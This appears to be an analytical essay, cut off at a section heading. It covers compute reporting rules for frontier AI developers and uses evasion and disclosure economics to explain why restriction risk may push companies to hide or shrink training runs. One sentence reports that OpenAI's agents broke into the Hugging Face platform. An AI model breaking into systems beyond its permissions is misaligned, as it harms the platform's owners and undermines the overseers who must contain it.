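# Disclosure incentives when compute reporting can trigger restriction

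## Compute reports and the restrictions they can bring

Compute reporting rules require the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and sometimes those that own the chips, to tell a public authority about their largest projects. The European Union and California have such rules in force. New York and Illinois start theirs in January 2027, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 until January 2025. Governments want these reports because large AI projects are hard to see from outside, and early notice gives officials time to act.

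If a compute report can lead to a delay or a ban, the people who hold the information have a reason to disclose less of it. They may understate a project's compute use, divide the project into smaller ones or move it abroad. The strength of this incentive depends on details such as where the law sets its threshold, who has to file, and what officials may do with the data. There is little direct evidence from AI because the rules are so new, but tax offices, aviation regulators, export control agencies and nuclear inspectors have faced similar problems for much longer.

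The *reporting line* is the amount of computing, or the number of chips, above which someone must report. A *restriction* is any limit that a report can lead to: a licence requirement, delay, denial, cap or ban. A *penalty* is a punishment for breaking the reporting rule itself, such as a fine for failing to file. Fear of a penalty encourages a company to report, while fear of a restriction discourages it.

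### What governments count, and why

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, until its outputs improve. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal points. The totals are so large that laws write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. Policy documents sometimes define FLOP as operations "per second", which would make a reporting threshold apply to speed instead of total compute.

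A *chip holding* is the stock of advanced AI chips that an organisation owns or controls. If each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second, ten thousand chips perform 10^19 operations per second. They reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in under twelve days and California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. A chip holding therefore shows what an organisation could train, even before any training begins. It doesn't show what the organisation has trained, because the same chips also run finished models for customers. For a popular model, that work can add up to far more computing than the training did.

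Training compute doesn't measure danger directly, but governments use it as a stand-in because it tracks what a model can do. As developers train models with more compute, data and parameters, prediction errors fall in a fairly regular way and practical abilities tend to grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists further attractions for a regulator: every model needs compute to train, developers can estimate the amount in advance, and outsiders can in principle verify it afterwards. A high threshold also leaves out universities and small firms, because the largest runs cost millions of dollars.

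Compute is still only a rough signal of what a model can do. Abilities do not rise as smoothly as errors fall. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do sums until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also let developers do more with less compute, and researchers estimate that these gains are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a result that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^24, which is below even the European threshold. There is also no agreed standard yet for what to count as training. The article concludes that a compute threshold should serve as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. That is sensible advice, but it also means that companies know the figure they report can trigger that scrutiny.

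### The federal rule that came and went

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. Anyone who acquired or possessed a sufficiently large computing cluster, meaning a mass of linked chips in one place, also had to report its existence, location and total capacity. In 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have put both kinds of report on a regular schedule. The bureau also administers export licences, so companies would have reported their training runs and clusters to an office with long experience of refusing permission.

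The proposal had not become a final rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 10^26 figure remained in use. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the high compute thresholds in later state bills to Biden's order. The California and New York laws did not adopt the duty to report clusters or any other requirement to declare chip holdings.

### The duties in December 2026

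Four enacted laws and one federal bill make up the main part of the picture.

| Rule | Reporting line | Who reports | To whom | Largest penalty | What the report can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 FLOP | The model's provider | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties on evaluation, risk, incidents and security; possibly a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
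| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | The public; Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | Review, and transfer to other authorities; no power to halt a model |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP; registration and extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | The developer | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; also $1,000 a day for a missing or false registration | Review, a place on a public list, and transfer to other authorities |
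| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | See statute | The developer | See statute | See statute | Sits beside a duty to undergo independent audits |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (**a bill, not law**) | Tiers by size of developer | Nobody yet | Nobody yet | None yet | As proposed: audits and continuing risk assessments |

The European rule comes closest to a literal compute report. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and the law classes such a model as one with systemic risk. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the market, must then notify the Commission within two weeks. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52*, that period can begin as soon as the provider knows that the model will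 cross the threshold. The notification must include information proving that the model has crossed the threshold or will do so. The provider may argue in the same filing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model as having systemic risk when no one has notified it about the model.

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) then requires the provider to evaluate the model and test it against attack, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission may also request that a provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Although this is called a request, *Article 101* (European Commission) allows the Commission to fine a provider that fails to comply. It can also fine a provider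 that intentionally or negligently breaches any other relevant provision, or that gives an incomplete or misleading answer to a formal demand for information. The maximum fine is €15 million for a company with turnover below €500 million and rises with turnover above that, reaching €300 million at €10 billion.

WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that these powers began on 2 August 2026 and that the AI Omnibus, which postponed other parts of the Act, left them unchanged.

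By contrast, *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) doesn't require developers to file their compute figures. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. These developers must publish a transparency report with each new model, covering details such as its release date, languages, intended uses and any conditions on use. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also publish a safety framework and send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

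A Californian developer that believes it is below the threshold of 10^26 operations has nothing to file under these provisions. The state therefore has no declaration to check, and it learns that a developer has crossed the threshold only when the developer acts as if it has. The civil penalties apply only to developers with larger revenue, so a smaller company above the threshold has duties under the chapter but faces none of its fines. For the larger developers, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

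New York adopted much of this, and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeats the compute threshold and the revenue tier almost word for word. The law firm Davis Polk (2026) identifies the differences: New York allows 72 hours for an incident report where California allows 15 days, lets its regulator write further rules, and omits whistleblower protection. New York also adds a registration requirement. From 1 January 2027, no developer in the larger tier may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives 10 November as the portal's opening date.

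That statement must list names, addresses, major owners and three contacts, and the office may require more. None of the listed items covers FLOP or chips. But filing still reveals that a company has trained or is training a model with more than 10^26 operations, because only such companies belong on the register, and the office publishes the list of those who have filed. A company that should be on the register but doesn't file faces a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, on top of any other penalty under the Act.

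Illinois goes further than New York and California in one respect. According to CSIS, SB 315 requires outside evaluation, which legislators in the other two states considered and then dropped.

The FRONTIER Act would replace this patchwork with a single national standard. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors drew it from the broader Great American AI Act, Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). A month later, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, described a push for a committee vote in September, with new language on containing models after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 17 September,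 Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act has not become law, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Inform, oblige, refuse

These rules impose different requirements on the same kind of company, and they differ most in what can happen after the company files. Some reports only inform officials, who may compile statistics from them, and the law attaches no consequence to the contents. California's incident reports are largely of this sort. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must summarize them anonymously each year, but it has no power to stop a model because of what it reads. New York's disclosure statement also belongs in this group, because the section sets out no ground on which the New York office could reject a complete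 statement. The ban on operating without a filed statement therefore differs from a licensing requirement, which would let the authority refuse.

Other reports bring further duties. The EU notification is the clearest case because it places the model in the class subject to obligations on testing, risk and security. In California and New York, no single notification triggers the duties. A company must produce frameworks and risk summaries once it crosses the compute and revenue thresholds, whether or not it has told anyone. Illinois, which requires audits, also belongs in this group.

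Some reports can lead to refusal. In export licensing, the standard example, a company describes a shipment or a service, and the government may forbid it. The US chip rule of November 2026 works this way, requiring licences for advanced chips in certain data centres that serve Chinese companies. None of the four AI laws in the table makes a developer wait for approval before training or releasing a model. The EU's power to request withdrawal comes closest, so reports under the European regime normally lead to further duties but can also lead to restriction.

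These kinds of rule place very different burdens on whoever must report. A report that only informs takes some staff time. Further duties cost money for as long as the model is in use, and a refusal can end the project. On paper, most developers today have little to fear from reporting, so a regulator could reasonably ask why anyone would withhold information.

In the EU, obligations follow from the compute, so a provider that does not notify the Commission is as bound by them as one that does. But the Commission can only enforce them against a model it knows about. Silence therefore lowers the chance of enforcement, which can be worth a good deal to a company for which compliance is expensive.

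Expectations also matter, because a company cannot take a filing back and has to guess what officials will do with it over several years, under laws that may change. The Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through secondary legislation. New York's office may pass incident reports and risk summaries to any other government body, and must consider sending them to the attorney general, who brings the penalty cases. California's authorities may forward incident reports to the federal government.

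Events in 2026 gave developers some reason to expect restrictions beyond those in the statutes. In April, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS recounts that the White House, until then firmly against new regulation, briefly explored a government review of such models before release. The order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme. On 12 June, however, the government issued an export control directive that barred people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. CSIS links this shift to the models' capabilities, not to any compute report. The episode therefore shows that the government can impose restrictions quickly and outside the reporting laws, but it does not prove that reporting leads to restriction.

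Europe has moved more gradually. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with providers its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. But the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, only three weeks after it gained the power to do so, as Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Requests and questions are much milder than a recall, but a cautious lawyer would notice that enforcement is moving in that direction.

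Evidence from the American states points mostly the other way. CSIS finds that the most demanding bills have failed while the modest ones became law. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains such a provision. A developer looking only at the states' record would expect more paperwork and few prohibitions. But developers also answer to federal and European authorities, and a small chance of losing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars can outweigh a fine of $1 million.

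Suppose a company plans to sell its next model in Europe, and the model is about to pass 10^25 FLOP. If the company notifies the Commission, the regulator learns about the model early, from the party that knows most about it. But the Commission then adds the model to a published list, can enforce the further duties in practice, and, as the one authority that can request a withdrawal, knows which model to examine. The company may therefore be worse off for supplying a report that the regulator needs.

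## When it pays a developer to report truthfully

A company whose next model is about to pass the European threshold can compare its expected losses from filing and from not filing. Simple algebra shows how much the decision depends on the penalty for not filing and how much on the fear of a restriction.

### The cost of filing and the cost of silence

A company that files pays *r*, the cost of the report itself: staff time, legal advice and the work of measuring the run. Officials now know about the run, and there is a chance *q* that they will restrict it. If they do, the company loses *L*, which includes delayed or cancelled revenue and the money it has sunk into a model that it cannot use as planned. The expected cost of filing is therefore:

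r + qL

A silent company avoids *r* but pays *c*, the extra expense and inconvenience of keeping a large project out of official sight. There is a chance *p* that officials find the run anyway. The company then owes the penalty *F* for failing to report, and it also faces the same chance of restriction as a company that filed. The expected cost of silence is:

c + p(F + qL)

Reporting pays when the cost of filing is no greater than the cost of silence:

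r + qL ≤ c + pF + pqL

Subtracting pqL from both sides gives the condition in its most useful form:

r + (1 − p)qL ≤ c + pF

The term (1 − p)qL is what a company gains by hiding. It is smaller than the full expected loss qL because some hidden runs are discovered, and officials can restrict those too. The right side contains the expense of concealment and the expected penalty, which only a silent company bears.

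All of these quantities are the company's own estimates. *F* is the fine it expects to pay, which may be far below the statutory maximum, and *p* is its private view of how good the inspectors are. The formula also treats the company as indifferent to risk, so a 10% chance of losing $100 million counts the same as a certain loss of $10 million.

### An illustrative case

Suppose filing costs $1 million, a restriction would cost the company $400 million, and officials restrict one in five of the runs they know about. Concealment costs $10 million, and officials discover three in ten hidden runs. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

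Filing then costs $1 million plus 20% of $400 million, or $81 million in expectation. Silence costs $10 million plus 30% of the same $80 million expected loss, or $34 million, plus 30% of the fine. Filing is cheaper only if 30% of the fine exceeds the $47 million difference, which requires a fine of more than about $157 million. A $1 million fine adds only $300,000 to the expected cost of silence.

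The maximum fines in California and New York are far below that. Only the European maximum, 3% of turnover, is in the right range. It would reach 157 million for a company with annual turnover of about 5.2 billion in the same currency.

Now suppose that officials restrict one known run in fifty instead of one in five. Filing costs the company $9 million and silence costs it $12.7 million, so it files. It would file even without the $1 million fine, because hiding the run alone costs $10 million. If hiding the run cost nothing, the fine would have to be $22 million to make the company file, even at this low chance of restriction.

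The table gives the smallest sufficient fine for other combinations, keeping the same filing cost, concealment cost and loss.

| Chance that officials restrict a known run | They find 10% of hidden runs | They find 30% | They find 60% | They find 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | No fine needed | No fine needed | No fine needed | No fine needed |
| 5% | $90 million | $17 million | No fine needed | No fine needed |
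| 10% | $270 million | $63 million | $12 million | No fine needed |
| 20% | $630 million | $157 million | $38 million | No fine needed |

When officials find 30% of hidden runs, each extra percentage point in the chance of restriction adds about $9.3 million to the fine needed to make truthful reporting worthwhile. Tripling the maximum fine from $1 million to $3 million can therefore have no net benefit if developers also come to think restriction is slightly more likely.

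Better detection makes the fine more likely and reduces what a company can gain by hiding a run. With a $1 million fine and a 20% chance of restriction, filing costs a company less than hiding once officials find about 88% of hidden runs. That rate is hard to reach, but unlike a very large fine, it doesn't depend on the company being able to pay.

Two of the formula's assumptions may be wrong, and correcting one raises the necessary fine while correcting the other lowers it. The formula assumes that a restriction costs a company as much on a hidden project as on a reported one, but a company caught late may already have earned money from the model. If a late restriction costs it only $200 million, the necessary fine in the first example rises from $157 million to about $197 million. The formula also assumes that officials restrict hidden runs no more often than reported ones, but they might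 treat concealment as a sign of danger. If they restricted two-thirds of the hidden runs they found, filing would cost less than hiding even without a fine. But they would then be using restriction partly as a punishment, and a court might object if the model was safe.

The chance of restriction also differs between companies. With a $1 million fine and the other figures unchanged, a company files only if it puts that chance below about 3.3%. A developer who has seen worrying test results has more reason to expect a restriction than one who hasn't. The register would then mostly list the projects that officials least need to know about, and a regulator who judged the industry by its filings would think it safer than it is.

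Some regulatory schemes are designed so that this self-selection helps the regulator. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that can stay out of the market or pay a fee to enter and pick a licence whose value depends on how its model performs in tests. If the regulator sets the terms well, a provider that breaks the requirements expects to lose money by entering and a compliant one expects to gain, so only compliant providers enter. A developer who can train a model unnoticed and use it internally has a third option, which the licence terms don't affect.

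### What the economics of evasion and confession adds

The reasoning above comes from the economics of crime. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that catching offenders is expensive, so a government can save money by catching fewer of them and punishing each more heavily. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this approach to income tax in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer chooses how much of his income to declare, and the tax office does not know how much he earned. If an audit finds undeclared income, he pays a penalty rate on it that is higher than the tax rate. He gains from hiding some income if the penalty rate times the chance of an audit is below the tax rate. With a 30% tax and a 60% penalty rate, the tax office would have to audit half of all taxpayers to make full declaration worthwhile.

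A taxpayer knows how much tax he will owe if he reports truthfully, because the statute sets the rate. A developer deciding whether to file a compute report has to guess whether officials will restrict the model, and much of its expected loss from reporting truthfully depends on that guess. The taxpayer can also declare part of his income, whereas a rule with a single threshold lets the developer choose only between filing and not filing.

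In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) study what happens when offenders can turn themselves in. In their basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act, and inspectors examine a share of the population and fine those who committed it. Someone who commits the act and doesn't report it faces an expected fine equal to the full fine multiplied by the chance of being examined. The legislator then lets anyone who confesses pay exactly that expected amount, for certain, and avoid inspection.

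Suppose the fine is $10 million and inspectors examine 30% of firms. A firm that has broken the rule pays $3 million if it confesses, the same as its expected fine if it stays silent, so it confesses. The reduced fine does not weaken deterrence, because a firm still deciding whether to break the rule faces the same expected cost of $3 million as before.

The saving comes from carrying out fewer examinations. Suppose 100 firms in 1,000 break the rule and inspectors examine 30% of the firms that haven't confessed. Without a confession scheme, they examine 300 firms. With one, the 100 offenders come forward and inspectors examine 270 of the other 900. Offenders that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a certain $3 million instead of facing a 30% chance of paying $10 million.

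Kaplow and Shavell then allowed for many acts of different seriousness. In the best scheme, truthful reporters face only the agreed sanction, and liars face the largest penalty available. Inspectors most often examine people who report no violation, and need not examine those who confess to the worst acts. This suggests that officials enforcing compute rules should audit companies that say they are below the threshold more than those that admit to being above it.

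Self-reports do not produce these savings in every case. A government that already watched every large data centre would save little from them, just as a police officer watching a road has to stand there whether or not some drivers confess to speeding. Processing the reports also costs money, though this cost should be small with only a handful of frontier developers.

Kaplow and Shavell also considered why many offenders stay silent. The discount for confessing is often too small given the odds of being caught. Some people underestimate the sanction or do not realise that they have broken a rule, and others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. All of these reasons could apply to AI developers. There is no agreed standard for counting training compute, so an honest company might not know that it has crossed a compute threshold.

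### Where the theory of confession stops

Confession theory, which is the basis for leniency programmes, fits a developer who has already missed a filing deadline, but most compute reports describe lawful activity. Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, for example, does not break any European rule, so a company that notifies the Commission is not admitting wrongdoing.

A legislator can discount a fine without losing much, because the fine is meant to deter and the discounted amount deters just as well. A restriction, however, is meant to stop a particular model from doing harm. Suppose that officials would normally restrict 20 of every 100 runs they knew about. Giving reporters the same 70% discount as in the confession example would mean promising to restrict only six of those 20 and let the other 14 go ahead, even though officials knew about them.

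Unlike confession, reporting also leaves the outcome uncertain. In the first numerical example, a company that files has a 20% chance of losing $400 million. A silent company has only a 6% chance of that loss, because officials must first find the run and then decide to restrict it. A cautious company might therefore favour silence more than the formula predicts, at least when the fine is small.

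In addition, an offender who confesses and pays has usually settled the matter, whereas a developer expects to train another model next year, under rules that officials may rewrite based on what they learned from its report.

### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. A factory that beat its production target one year would usually get a higher target the next. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes how a manager weighs the reward for doing well now against the harder targets that will follow. The *ratchet effect* is the tendency to hold back output or information because whoever sets the terms will use it to set harsher ones later.

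*Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) analyzes a planner and a firm that deal with each other twice. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, while the planner knows only the probability of each. To keep a low-productivity firm operating, the planner has to offer fairly generous terms. A high-productivity firm has lower costs, so it earns a surplus on those terms. This surplus grows as the planner becomes more confident that productivity is low.

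The productive firm therefore has a reason to look ordinary in the first period. Producing less reduces its profit now, but keeps the planner from learning its true ability and earns the firm softer terms later. The firm reveals its ability only if the profit it would lose by pretending is at least as large as the discounted future surplus that pretending would protect. The planner can encourage the firm to reveal it by offering a larger first-period bonus, but when the future matters a great deal and the two kinds of firm are similar, the necessary bonus can cost more than the information is worth.

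In a compute regime, the sensitive information might be that a developer has built a very capable model with unusually little compute. Once officials see this, they have a reason to lower the threshold or add duties, and the developer's later models will bear the cost. Let *K* be the present value of those later costs. Like the risk of an immediate restriction, they arise only if officials learn about the run, so the condition becomes:

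r + (1 − p)(qL + K) ≤ c + pF

In the mild version of the example, with a 2% chance of restriction and a $1 million fine, filing was cheaper by $3.7 million. A future cost of about $5.3 million is enough to make not filing cheaper. That is just over 1% of the cost of a single restriction, so even a slight fear of tighter rules can outweigh a penalty that looked sufficient.

The comparison with a factory is imperfect because a planner sets a target for one factory, while a lower compute threshold applies to every developer, including rivals. A company might also expect officials to learn the same facts from a competitor's filing or from published research, in which case withholding them would do little to prevent a restriction. The ratchet effect should be strongest when a developer knows something that no one else is likely to reveal.

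*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested whether people hold back in a laboratory game where workers could expect firms to answer higher output with tougher requirements or lower pay. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and competition nearly eliminated the effect. A developer who wants to sell in Europe has only one Commission to deal with, so its position looks closer to the condition without competition. The experiment is limited evidence about developers, though, because it was a game about pay, and a developer's decision concerns a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

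A regulator could remove the incentive by promising not to use current reports to set later terms. Freixas and colleagues show that their planner would always prefer to make such a binding promise if it could. Being able to commit cannot leave the planner worse off, because it can commit to what it would have done anyway.

Keeping the promise is harder. The planner in their account remains free to change the scheme, and a successor may feel no duty to honour it. Unforeseen information may also arrive, and a plan that covered every possibility would be very costly to write. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, make the related point that whoever holds discretion in an organisation can use the information others reveal.

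AI regulators have considerable discretion over their thresholds and rules. The revocation of the federal reporting duty relieved developers, but it also showed how little one administration's reporting policy binds the next. Some flexibility is desirable in a field that changes this fast. A regulator that promised never to tighten its rules might regret it within a year, so any promise has to be narrower than that, and legal devices for making it credible matter.

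### Can officials learn from silence?

According to one well-known argument, a regulator may need none of this, because a party's silence reveals what it is hiding. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates this with a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, but the buyer does not. The seller is allowed to stay silent but not to lie.

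Suppose the seller makes no statement. If the box held any apples, say three, the seller could have truthfully promised at least three and charged more, so the buyer concludes that there are none. A promise of at least six must likewise mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The buyer assumes the worst consistent with the seller's words, so the seller does best to disclose the exact number.

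Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, and gave a regulated firm facing a regulator as one example. His reasoning would apply to compute if every developer knew its training total and could prove it. Developers below the threshold would prove theirs to avoid further duties. Officials would then treat any developer that offered no proof as above the threshold, so a developer would gain nothing by staying silent.

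The argument needs strong assumptions. The regulator must know that the company has the information, the company must be able to prove it cheaply, and false statements must be impossible or quickly exposed. Milgrom stated that the buyer in his model can detect when the seller is withholding something. He suggested a way to model a seller who can hide how much he knows, but left the analysis to others.

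In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Dye supposed that company managers sometimes have no information to disclose. Jung and Kwon developed the idea in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). When a manager discloses nothing, investors cannot tell whether the manager is uninformed or hiding bad news. Managers with good news therefore disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent because they may be taken for uninformed.

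Grossman's apple example shows how large the effect can be. If every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely and half the sellers have never looked inside their boxes, an unlabelled box is worth about 41 apples to a buyer, because many of the silent sellers do not know what they have. A seller who has counted fewer than that, say 30, does better by saying nothing. Even if nine sellers in ten know their number, those who have counted fewer than about 24 apples stay silent.

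Almost every company in the world is below the compute reporting threshold and has nothing to file, which is an even simpler innocent explanation for silence. If five of 100 silent AI companies have crossed the threshold, an official who treated silence as an admission would be wrong about the other 95.

A legislator could make a failure to report more informative by requiring every company that holds many chips to state whether it has crossed the threshold. A missing answer would then be easy to notice, and a company that wanted to hide a run would have to lie, which usually carries a heavier penalty than not filing. The drawback is extra paperwork for companies that have done nothing of interest to the regulator.

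Asking for more documents may not help. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer could absorb only a limited number of facts, so the seller presented the most favourable ones. A small AI office that receives hundreds of pages of test results could face the same problem, unless it chooses for itself which results to examine.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for reputation. If customers and investors would punish a company for hiding a run, their reaction would have the same effect as a larger fine. In the first example, a $1 million fine would be sufficient only if exposure also cost the company about $156 million in lost business. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, that is nearly a third of a year's sales. A consumer company might fear a loss that large, but a developer that keeps its best models for internal use has fewer customers to lose.

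Potential whistleblowers are probably a bigger deterrent. A large training run involves many people, and any of them could tell the authorities. If 50 employees know about a hidden run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is roughly 39%. Combined with the 30% chance that officials find the run by other means, the total chance of detection is about 58%. The necessary fine then falls from $157 million to about $43 million.

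Those chances are unlikely to be fully independent, because colleagues share loyalties and fears. Employees may also worry about their own liability. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes for companies that report themselves often also protect the employees involved, but schemes aimed at employees are rare. For AI, *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, recommends stronger whistleblower protection and research into tracking compute use.

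Trade secrets, by contrast, give developers a reason to withhold compute figures. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's cash flows. A precise compute figure can be proprietary in this sense because rivals could use it to estimate what a model cost and how efficiently its developer trains. Singh and colleagues observe that trade-secret protection often stops regulators from getting inside information about AI systems.

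The cost of filing, *r*, includes the risk of a leak, so it is much higher than the cost of staff time alone. If that risk raised *r* from $1 million to $20 million, the fine needed in the mild example would rise from zero to $52 million. Handling the data confidentially would lower the fine again, and officials would keep their full power to restrict a model.

Some companies may want regulation because a place on an official register can reassure customers and a demanding rule can burden small companies more than large ones. For them, filing has a benefit that partly offsets its drawbacks. *Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among those who have publicly supported approval regulation, under which a developer would need permission before starting a very large training run.

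Public support for a rule is weak evidence that a company will follow it. An executive may sincerely want every developer to report and still hesitate when a filing could delay the company's next release. *Certified Safe* puts non-compliance through unsanctioned deployment, including use inside the company, first among the challenges its scheme would face.

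## Setting the reporting line, and how developers behave near it

A developer whose planned run is slightly above the reporting line can report it, hide it, or train a slightly smaller model that doesn't have to be reported. Higher fines and better detection don't discourage the third option, because it breaks no rule. How many developers would choose it depends on how much their treatment changes at the line and how much they lose by staying below it.

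### Why a single line creates a notch

A *notch* is a threshold where going slightly over sharply raises total cost. A customer could hardly tell a model trained with 0.99 × 10^26 operations from one trained with 1.01 × 10^26. But for a Californian company that has never crossed the 10^26 threshold, only the larger model triggers the duties of SB 53.

A little algebra shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose that every doubling of training compute adds the same amount to what a model will earn, and that the developer has chosen the size at which the last dollar of compute just pays for itself. Call its compute bill at that size *B*. If the developer trains with only a fraction *x* of that compute, it loses:

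B × [ln(1/x) − (1 − x)]

The logarithm represents lost earnings, and 1 − x represents the saving on compute. Cutting the run by 10% costs the developer only about 0.5% of *B*, and cutting it by 20% costs about 2.3%, because the operations it gives up would have earned little more than they cost. Halving the run costs about 19%.

Suppose that crossing the line brings duties that cost 5% of the compute bill, or $10 million on a $200 million run. Every developer whose preferred run is up to about 1.4 times the line would do better by cutting back to it. If the duties cost 1%, the same would be true up to about 1.16 times the line. SB 53's present duties are mostly paperwork, so their cost is probably at the low end, but a real prospect of restriction would raise it quickly.

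A developer that wants to use 8 × 10^25 operations would have to give up seven-eighths of its run to stay below a reporting line of 10^25, and on the same assumptions it would lose about 1.2 times its entire compute bill. Few frontier developers would therefore be tempted to stay below a line set far under what a competitive model needs, but smaller companies whose plans fall near that line would have a new reason to do so. A low line also covers more models that pose little danger, which is the risk that the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) attaches to a broad definition of the frontier.

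### What taxpayers did at notches

Economists have good evidence on notches from tax systems, where governments set many thresholds and hold records on everyone near them. In *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities* (2013), Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied Pakistan's income tax, which applied one rate to a person's entire income and raised that rate at each bracket boundary.

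Suppose the tax rate on all of a person's income rises from 10% to 12.5% once they earn more than 500,000 rupees. Someone who earns exactly 500,000 keeps 450,000, while someone who earns 510,000 keeps only 446,250. Nobody with a free choice would report an income between 500,000 and about 514,000, because reporting 500,000 would leave them with more money.

Kleven and Waseem used the tax authority's records to plot how many people reported each level of income. They found *bunching*, an unusual number of reported incomes just below a boundary, and a shortage just above it. Most people just above a boundary who would have been better off with a slightly smaller income stayed there anyway. Kleven and Waseem attributed this to frictions, such as the difficulty of adjusting one's income and not knowing about the boundary. Wage earners reacted less than the self-employed, who have more control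 over what they report.

A frontier developer resembles a self-employed taxpayer in having control over which side of a threshold it falls on. It plans a training run to a budget, can stop training when it likes, and has lawyers who know where the reporting line is. The kinds of frictions that kept many Pakistani taxpayers from moving below a tax threshold should therefore prevent far fewer developers from staying below the reporting line.

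At those boundaries the tax itself went up. In *Under the Radar*, Miguel Almunia and David Lopez-Rodriguez (2018) studied a line where only the monitoring changed, which is closer to compute reporting. The Spanish tax agency's Large Taxpayers Unit monitored firms with more than €6 million in annual operating revenue more closely than other offices monitored smaller firms. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez counted the firms in each narrow band of reported revenue and compared the counts near the line with a smooth curve fitted to the bands further away. More firms than the curve predicted reported revenue just below €6 million.

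The costs these firms declared suggested that many had under-reported their sales rather than sold less. The bunching was also stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail, where extra inspectors are a greater threat because they can check a firm's figures against invoices. The same could happen with AI. If cloud companies keep good records of computing work, a developer finds it harder to lie about a large run and has more reason to stay below the line at which officials start reading those records.

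The Spanish result shows that closer scrutiny is enough to change what firms report, even without a new tax. But many of those firms were probably evading tax, which made an inspection expensive for them. A developer with a safe model and good records has less to fear from scrutiny, so developers may well respond less than the Spanish firms did.

### Which operations count

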